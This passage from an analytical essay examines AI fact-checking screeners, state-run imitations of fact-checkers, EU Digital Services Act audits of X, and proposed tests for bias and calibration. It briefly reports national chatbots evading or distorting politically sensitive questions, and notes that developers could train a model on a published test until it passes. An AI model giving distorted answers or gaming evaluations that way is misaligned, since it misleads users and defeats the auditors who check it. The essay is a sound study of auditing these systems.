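No official in this dispute declared a particular news story true or false, but a rating company that faces legal bills and lost customers has a reason to rate the government's favourite outlets more leniently. Researchers often use its ratings as the ground truth when they test AI screeners, so changes to the ratings could raise or lower a chatbot's score even if the chatbot had not changed.

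### States that copy fact-checking

In Russia, organisations close to the state imitate independent fact-checkers. Gregory Asmolov, who studies digital politics at King's College London, gives examples in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, a commentary published in July 2026. One is War on Fakes, a state-backed project that endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the established International Fact-Checking Network.

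Some projects recruit the public. During the Covid pandemic, Coronafake asked Russians to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, including official death counts. Lapsha.Media lets users submit their own analysis of supposed fakes. These projects are a little like Community Notes, but they sort claims by whether they match the government's version, while a Community Note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. Asmolov admits that outsiders can't easily tell how many people take part.

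In his subtler example, from Iran, fact-checkers linked to the government pointed out that someone had altered pictures of protests with AI, then presented this as proof that the protests were staged. The first claim can be true without supporting the second. These fact-checkers would get full marks on a test that scored only their finding about the pictures.

National AI models can have the same limits built in. DeepSeek's Chinese chatbot often responds that sensitive subjects in Chinese politics are beyond its scope. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT give heavily restricted answers about the war in Ukraine. Journalists also found that each country's models avoid the other's politics. Asmolov sees this as mutual alignment, but it doesn't prove that the two governments agreed on anything. The companies may be trying not to offend an ally.

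The tests he cites date from early 2025, but NewsGuard's later audit of Chinese chatbots suggests that the problem persists. American models have also given distorted answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, so the problem isn't confined to models from authoritarian countries.

Asmolov is cautious about how far the two trends have merged. The head of Russia's state news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify false information and its sources. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not as evidence that such a system works. His larger claim is a forecast that national models will produce incompatible truths and leave people with fewer shared facts.

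The forecast could be wrong, because rival models might also help. A Russian who asks both YandexGPT and ChatGPT about the war would at least learn that their answers conflict. But this only works for people who can use both, and according to Asmolov, Russia has begun drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

He suggests that AI systems should show how different groups understand an event and stop judging what is true. To avoid treating every story as equally valid, a system would separate verifiable facts from contested interpretations and from the assumptions behind them. He calls this idea largely untested.

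It would probably help with questions such as who is to blame for a war. It seems less useful against a government that controls the model, because that government could have an inconvenient fact, such as who shelled a monastery, listed as a contested interpretation. If the government can't persuade people of its own account, it may settle for leaving them unsure.

### What automation would change

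India's unit might have done all its work by hand. As Patel complained, the government never showed how the unit would operate, and the rule would have let officials adopt a language model's verdicts without telling anyone. None of Asmolov's examples is a confirmed case of a state removing posts on an AI system's verdict alone. Claims about the effects of combining legal force with automation are therefore predictions, though parts of them follow from simple arithmetic.

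The most obvious difference is speed, since a state system as fast as Grok could flag a post before most readers had seen it. This would be valuable for stopping a forged evacuation order during a flood, but dangerous if the post were a true report that embarrassed a minister, because the government could remove it before other people could copy or confirm it.

A high volume of flags would weaken the safeguards that make state decisions tolerable. If an automated unit flagged 10,000 posts a day, and a review committee like the one for India's blocking orders met every two months to examine 500 cases, the committee would see fewer than one in 1,000 of the 600,000 flags made between meetings. If 5% of the flags were wrong, there would be 30,000 mistakes, and the committee would find about 25 of them.

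A random sample of 500 would still let the committee estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, which is enough to order a redesign or shut the system down. Reviewing the sample wouldn't restore the other 29,975 posts. Going to court is even slower, and few people would hire a lawyer over one post.

Hidden rules may be the hardest part to control. Kamra could challenge India's rule within days because the government had published it, and Chandurkar could object to the word "misleading" because he could read it. A court can't examine an instruction in a system prompt unless someone discloses it. The rule may not even be written down. If a government trained a model on ten years of its own unit's verdicts, and the unit had usually ignored false praise of the government, the model would learn to ignore it too.

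Outsiders could detect this by testing the system with matched claims. They might write 200 false statements that flatter the government and 200 equally false ones that criticise it, then compare how often the system flags each group. If it flagged 60% of the flattering statements and 90% of the critical ones, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. But outsiders would need either permission to run the test or a public version of the system, and a government that benefits from the gap has little reason to offer either.

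## Who audits the screeners now

In the European Union, outsiders have a legal right to examine some private screening systems. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits, give researchers data and deal with outside bodies that settle users' disputes. The European Commission fined X under the same act over its blue check. Fact-checkers certify one another under a code, and researchers have proposed tests for AI systems. The value of each arrangement depends on whether the checker is independent, what it can see, what standard it applies and what happens when it finds a fault.

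### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large platform or search engine to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the report must recommend improvements. The platform pays for the audit and publishes the result.

The Commission has designated 28 services as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It added ChatGPT, as a search engine, on 31 August 2026 (Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, so ChatGPT's first audit is still to come.

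Two parts of the Act matter most for claim screening. Article 15 requires platforms to report on their content moderation every year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and public debate. An auditor would examine how a platform handles misinformation under these two articles.

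X has published audits by two firms. *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) gives FTI Consulting's findings for the year to August 2024. X then hired the accountancy firm BDO, whose *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the next ten months.

| What the auditor examined | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair and consistent enforcement of X's rules | Inconsistent | Positive |
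| Yearly report on moderation | Too little detail on automated tools, including their accuracy | Positive |
| Careful handling of users' reports of illegal content | Too little evidence to judge | No conclusion |
| Analysis and reduction of risks to society | Negative | No conclusion |
| Overall opinion | Negative | Negative |

X may have improved between the two audits, but BDO also used an undemanding standard. The law requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", which BDO's report defines as acting in accordance with X's policies. The report lists two steps for checking this, making inquiries and inspecting X's published rules, and neither involved looking at individual decisions. FTI had found that X seemed to treat "verified" accounts and those with many followers differently from others, which nobody could discover by reading the rules.

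BDO lists 11 steps for checking X's report on moderation, such as confirming that X published the number of complaints it received and the number of decisions it reversed. None of the steps mentions accuracy or error rates, although BDO quotes the part of the law that covers them just above the list. FTI complained that X disclosed too little about accuracy and didn't break the figures down by language. But its summary of findings doesn't describe any test in which FTI re-judged a sample of the tools' decisions.

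Auditors also saw less than they needed. FTI says it collected less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged. Of the 75 requirements in its audit, BDO reached a positive conclusion on 51, some with comments. For another 14, X had reported no cases, so BDO examined only the design of X's procedures. BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, which included the main duties on risks to society, because the Commission was already investigating X over them.

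### Auditors who decline to judge

BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) explains the reasoning. The Commission may have evidence that the auditor hasn't seen, and an auditor whose opinion later clashes with the Commission's could face legal trouble. In the first round, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress also got no opinion on risks to society. Albert cites legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows auditors to withhold an opinion.

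The auditors' worry has some basis. FTI, which ignored the guidance, concluded that X met the requirement to keep a public archive of advertisements, though it found the archive awkward to search. The Commission later fined X over the same archive. Still, if auditors stay silent on whatever the Commission is investigating, and the investigation and appeals take years, the public goes that long without an outside opinion on the subjects where it most needs one.

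X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risks to society, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. It then replaced FTI with a firm that could be expected to withhold its opinion. Albert concedes that the Act doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor, and that some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress had switched auditors.

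An auditor can criticize a platform and still keep it as a client. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years running, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. But platforms always choose their own auditors, and Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* points out that many of the first auditors already had business with the platforms.

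Auditors don't share a standard either. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms' rules on disclosing paid posts by influencers. The auditors interpreted the requirement differently, and some were more rigorous than others, but all eight platforms passed.

The overall results are hard to interpret. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work at KPMG, count 23 services in the second round of audits, 19 of them with a negative overall opinion. But KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) finds that only 6% of the individual opinions were negative. A single failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 75 requirements and an independent 6% chance of failing each, its chance of a negative overall opinion would be

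$$1 - 0.94^{75} \approx 0.99$$

so the overall opinion barely distinguishes a good platform from a bad one. BDO's negative opinion on X didn't even reflect a failure. BDO says it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten requirements it couldn't judge.

The 6% is down from 11% in the first round, which KPMG calls a steady improvement. The drop could also result from auditors declining to judge. If they reached 1,000 conclusions in the first year, 110 of them negative, and declined to judge 50 of those 110 the following year, the negative share would fall to about 6% even if no platform had changed anything.

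### What the audits leave out

A platform can also keep a screener out of its risk reports. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) says that X did not assess Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, although Grok is built into X. She argues that the law required X to include it, and wants the Commission to say clearly which connected systems must be included. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledges that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir say it mostly treats the images as a problem from elsewhere.

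Auditors have recently begun to check promises about misinformation as well. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) covers the first reports since the EU recognised its code of conduct on disinformation under the Act. That recognition made signatories' compliance with the code subject to yearly audits. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have signed the code. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* places the first audits of the code in the 2025–2026 round. X left the code in 2023, so it has no commitments under the code for auditors to check.

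Scott and Jahangir warn that even the newest reports, some of which are still unpublished, don't establish whether platforms keep people safe. For example, TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it isn't clear how many it missed. Assuming every label was right, TikTok caught about 95% of AI-generated videos if there were 80 million in total, and about 25% if there were 300 million. The number of labels also doesn't show how many videos were labelled by mistake.

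### Data for researchers

Researchers could measure these errors themselves if they had the data. Article 40 of the Act lets eligible researchers use a platform's public data and lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data. Counting wrongful removals requires non-public data, because removed posts are no longer publicly available. The detailed rules for requesting it took effect only on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Both of X's auditors reported that no vetted researcher had yet requested non-public data.

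Even public data has been hard for researchers to get. The European Commission has made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over this, which could lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. X has now promised to give eligible researchers free access and to change its terms so they can scrape public data. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan*, an outside auditor will check these changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full. This is much stronger than the yearly audit, whose recommendations X was able to reject.

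The Commission has also been secretive, refusing a request for a large social media platform's 2023 risk report. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration. The complainant had written in September 2024, so although the decision favoured openness, it came too late to be much use for checking a fast-changing system.

### Appeals and what they reveal

A user who thinks a platform has wrongly removed a post can complain to the platform, then take the case to a certified dispute body under Article 21. The platform must cooperate in good faith and pays the fees if the user wins, but the body can't force the platform to restore the post. BDO says X reported no such cases in the ten months it examined.

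An appeal is of little use if the user can't present evidence. The Commission found that Meta didn't let people explain why they disagreed with a decision or attach supporting documents. Someone whose accurate post Meta had removed couldn't use the complaint form to send the official figures that proved it. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, and has four months to do so.

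Appeals correct individual mistakes but are a poor measure of how many mistakes a system makes. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal one in ten of the wrongful removals and one in 50 of the rest, and reviewers decide every case correctly. The reviewers would overturn 1,000 of 2,800 appealed removals, or about 36%, although only 10% of all removals were wrong.

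| | Posts removed | Appeals | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rightly removed | 90,000 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 |

The platform could report that it reversed only 1% of its removals, while a critic could report that 36% of appeals succeeded. The true error rate is 10%, and only a random sample of all removals would show it. None of these figures include false negatives, because people don't appeal decisions to leave their posts up.

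### The fact-checkers' code

Human fact-checkers have a simpler arrangement. The International Fact-Checking Network asks its members to be non-partisan, to be open about their sources, funding and methods, and to correct their mistakes honestly. An applicant submits evidence that it meets these standards. An outside assessor, often a journalism academic, writes a report, and the network's board decides whether to accept the applicant. Members must renew regularly and can lose their status.

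Losing certification can be expensive for fact-checkers, since Meta has required those it pays to hold a recognised one. Critics object that the profession is certifying itself. The International Fact-Checking Network belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism organisation that also owns PolitiFact, a member of the network. Outside assessors help with this, but the profession still makes the final decision.

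The code sets out how a fact-checker should work but doesn't set a maximum error rate, so an organisation could meet every commitment and still reach wrong verdicts. But members have to publish their reasons and sources with each verdict, so readers can find those mistakes. When a platform's classifier removes a post without explanation, readers have no reasons or sources to check.

### What released code can't show

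Publishing code lets anyone inspect a screening system without waiting for an auditor or regulator. Outsiders can read how the bridging algorithm scores a Community Note and, because X also releases the ratings, recalculate the results.

An auditor who has only the code can see that the software removes a post when its score reaches 0.9. But if a trained model produces the score, the reason a particular post got 0.9 is spread across millions of numbers in the model. The company may also run a different version from the one it published. To check, an outsider needs to be able to submit test posts to the live system and compare its answers with the published version's. Public records can change too, as Grokipedia's edit log did, so someone outside the company has to keep a copy.

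Even with complete code and data, someone still has to decide which of the screener's verdicts were wrong.

### Judging whether an AI system should have known better

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed a standard for such decisions. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system could reasonably have been expected to recognise as likely false. Negligence is easier to judge than lying because nobody has to establish what the system believed or intended.

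They suggested two kinds of institution to apply the standard. One would test systems before release, much as regulators test new cars. The other would handle complaints about what a system said after its release. If a chatbot with web search denied that the mayor of New York was the mayor, the second body could easily call that negligent, but it might excuse a wrong answer about a fire that had started ten minutes earlier.

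Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. A body that decides what an AI system should have known also has to decide what was known, and a government that controlled the body could punish companies whose systems contradicted the government. The disputed power of India's fact-check unit was similar but applied to people's posts. Rival bodies with different owners would reduce the danger here too, especially if each had to publish the evidence for its rulings.

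### A flip test for political bias

Forethought's "epistemic virtue evals", a set of tests for AI systems, are less exposed to capture because some of them don't need an official answer key. Forethought imagines an open collection with regular rankings, aimed mostly at journalists and other people who compare models closely. It also expects developers to improve whatever the tests measure.

In a flip test, the tester swaps the organisation, ideology or client connected with a position, keeps everything else the same and compares the answers. Forethought suggests using this to check whether a model favours the company that made it. The test can also reveal partisan bias in a claim screener.

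For example, the tester invents a senator called Laura Hill and writes, "Senator Hill, a Democrat, says unemployment in her state fell from 5% to 4% last year." A table supplied with the claim gives the actual figures as 5.0% and 4.4%. In the second version, Hill is a Republican. The claim is equally accurate in both, so the screener should give the same verdict. Borderline claims like this probably reveal bias best, since even a biased model may judge an obvious falsehood the same way whoever says it. An invented politician works better than a real one because changing a real senator's party would introduce a second error.

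Suppose the tester runs 400 such pairs, with these results:

| | Republican version flagged | Republican version passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Democratic version flagged** | 150 | 14 |
| **Democratic version passed** | 34 | 202 |

The screener flagged 46% of the Republican versions and 41% of the Democratic ones, a gap of five points. All the evidence of bias comes from the 48 pairs with different verdicts. If *n* is the number of pairs, *d* the share with different verdicts and *δ* the gap, the 95% interval is

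$$\delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}} = 0.05 \pm 0.034$$

or about 1.6 to 8.4 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the tester needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. The number depends heavily on how often the two verdicts differ.

| Pairs with different verdicts | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap |
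|---|---|
| 5% | 150 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 30% | 930 |

If the tester used unrelated claims instead of pairs, detecting the difference between 46% and 41% would take about 1,500 claims from each party. The flip test therefore saves a lot of work, but it is easy to overestimate how much evidence the pairs provide. If the tester writes 20 claims and makes 20 versions of each by changing only the senator's name, the results within each group will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.2, the 400 pairs are worth only

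$$\frac{400}{1+19\times 0.2} \approx 83$$

independent ones, which is too few in every row of the table.

Some differences will also be random, so the tester should run some identical pairs to see how often the verdict changes by chance. Asking about each version several times and taking the most common verdict reduces this randomness, so the tester needs fewer pairs.

A screener can pass the flip test and still be useless or unfair. For example, one that flags every claim passes with a gap of zero. The test also doesn't show which posts a screener chooses to check, which was the concern about X's note writer. A developer could also train a model on the published test until it passed. Forethought proposes changing the methods from time to time. A tester could keep each new set of claims secret until after the test, then publish it so that others could check the scoring.

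Forethought would test for flattery in a similar way, but would vary the user's apparent opinion instead of the speaker's party. This may be the more important test for a chatbot that remembers its users' politics.

### Testing whether 90% means 90%

Calibration is another of Forethought's tests. A screener is well calibrated if about 90% of the claims it calls 90% likely to be false really are false. The test requires claims with known answers, so it works best for predictions and publicly available numbers.

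Poor calibration can make a removal rule harmful even when its threshold is set correctly. Under the earlier rule, a platform removes claims only if they are at least 90% likely to be false, because a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed falsehood. Suppose the screener gives a set of claims a 90% chance of being false, but only 75% of them are. For every 100 removals, the platform then prevents 75 units of harm and causes 25 × 9 = 225.

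Good calibration isn't enough either. If 2% of claims are false, a screener that gives every claim a 2% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the false claims from the true ones. Forethought would therefore use proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which also reward forecasters for separating likely claims from unlikely ones. It would penalise vague answers too, and proposes a strict mode that scores every claim a careful reader could take from the model's text.

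Marchal and colleagues similarly want AI systems that shape public knowledge to demonstrate competence and intellectual honesty, and to make falsifiable claims. They also worry that human review of these systems could become obsolete as AI takes over producing knowledge. If AI also runs the flip tests, people will at least need to check a sample of the results.

### Who checks the auditors

An auditor needs checking for the same reason a screener does, and so does whoever checks the auditor. Albert reports that the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in work unrelated to X. BDO was being checked, but it took years to catch the problem.

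In practice, nobody has to complete an endless chain of checks. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about education. A teacher's judgement carries authority even though teachers make mistakes, because a student who disagrees can consult another teacher or a textbook and get the mark changed. Students who ask a chatbot whether they have understood something have no such procedure. The paper proposes a public map of how concepts relate, which would record who contributed each link, what evidence supports it and when someone last checked it. Teachers could then dispute a particular link without having to understand the whole model.

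Each level of checking also takes less work than the one before. If one auditor rechecks a random 400 of a screener's verdicts, as in the earlier example, a second auditor could recheck 40 of those. If the first auditor got 10% of them wrong, whether through carelessness or to please the client, the second has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of those mistakes. A third person could review the few cases where the two auditors disagree.

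A second auditor can check the first only if the first publishes its cases and evidence. A report that only marks a requirement "Positive" leaves nothing to recheck. The two auditors also need to have different sources of error. Another firm from the European Contact Group would probably have withheld the same ten conclusions as BDO. If a regulator assigned the auditors and the platform only paid them, the platform couldn't replace a strict firm with a lenient one, though the regulator might choose firms that suited its own interests.

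Appeals bring in people with a strong motive to find mistakes. Someone whose post was wrongly removed often knows the facts better than any auditor, and the system has no work to do until they complain. But people can't appeal if they don't know that a platform has shown their posts to fewer people, so the platform has to tell them.

None of these designs settles disagreements about what counts as misleading. Two honest auditors could examine the phrase "killer vaccine", agree on every figure and still give different verdicts, which is the circle Williams described. Publishing both sets of reasons at least shows readers that the auditors disagree about a judgement rather than the number of deaths.

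Few people will read hundreds of pages of audits to find such disagreements. Scott and Jahangir's publication has built a library of the Digital Services Act reports that an AI assistant can search, and each passage it returns comes with a page number. The search finds only exact words and can misread tables, so an assistant looking for "error rates" may miss a passage about "accuracy". A reader can check a returned passage by opening the page, but still has to read the whole report to confirm that it never mentions something.
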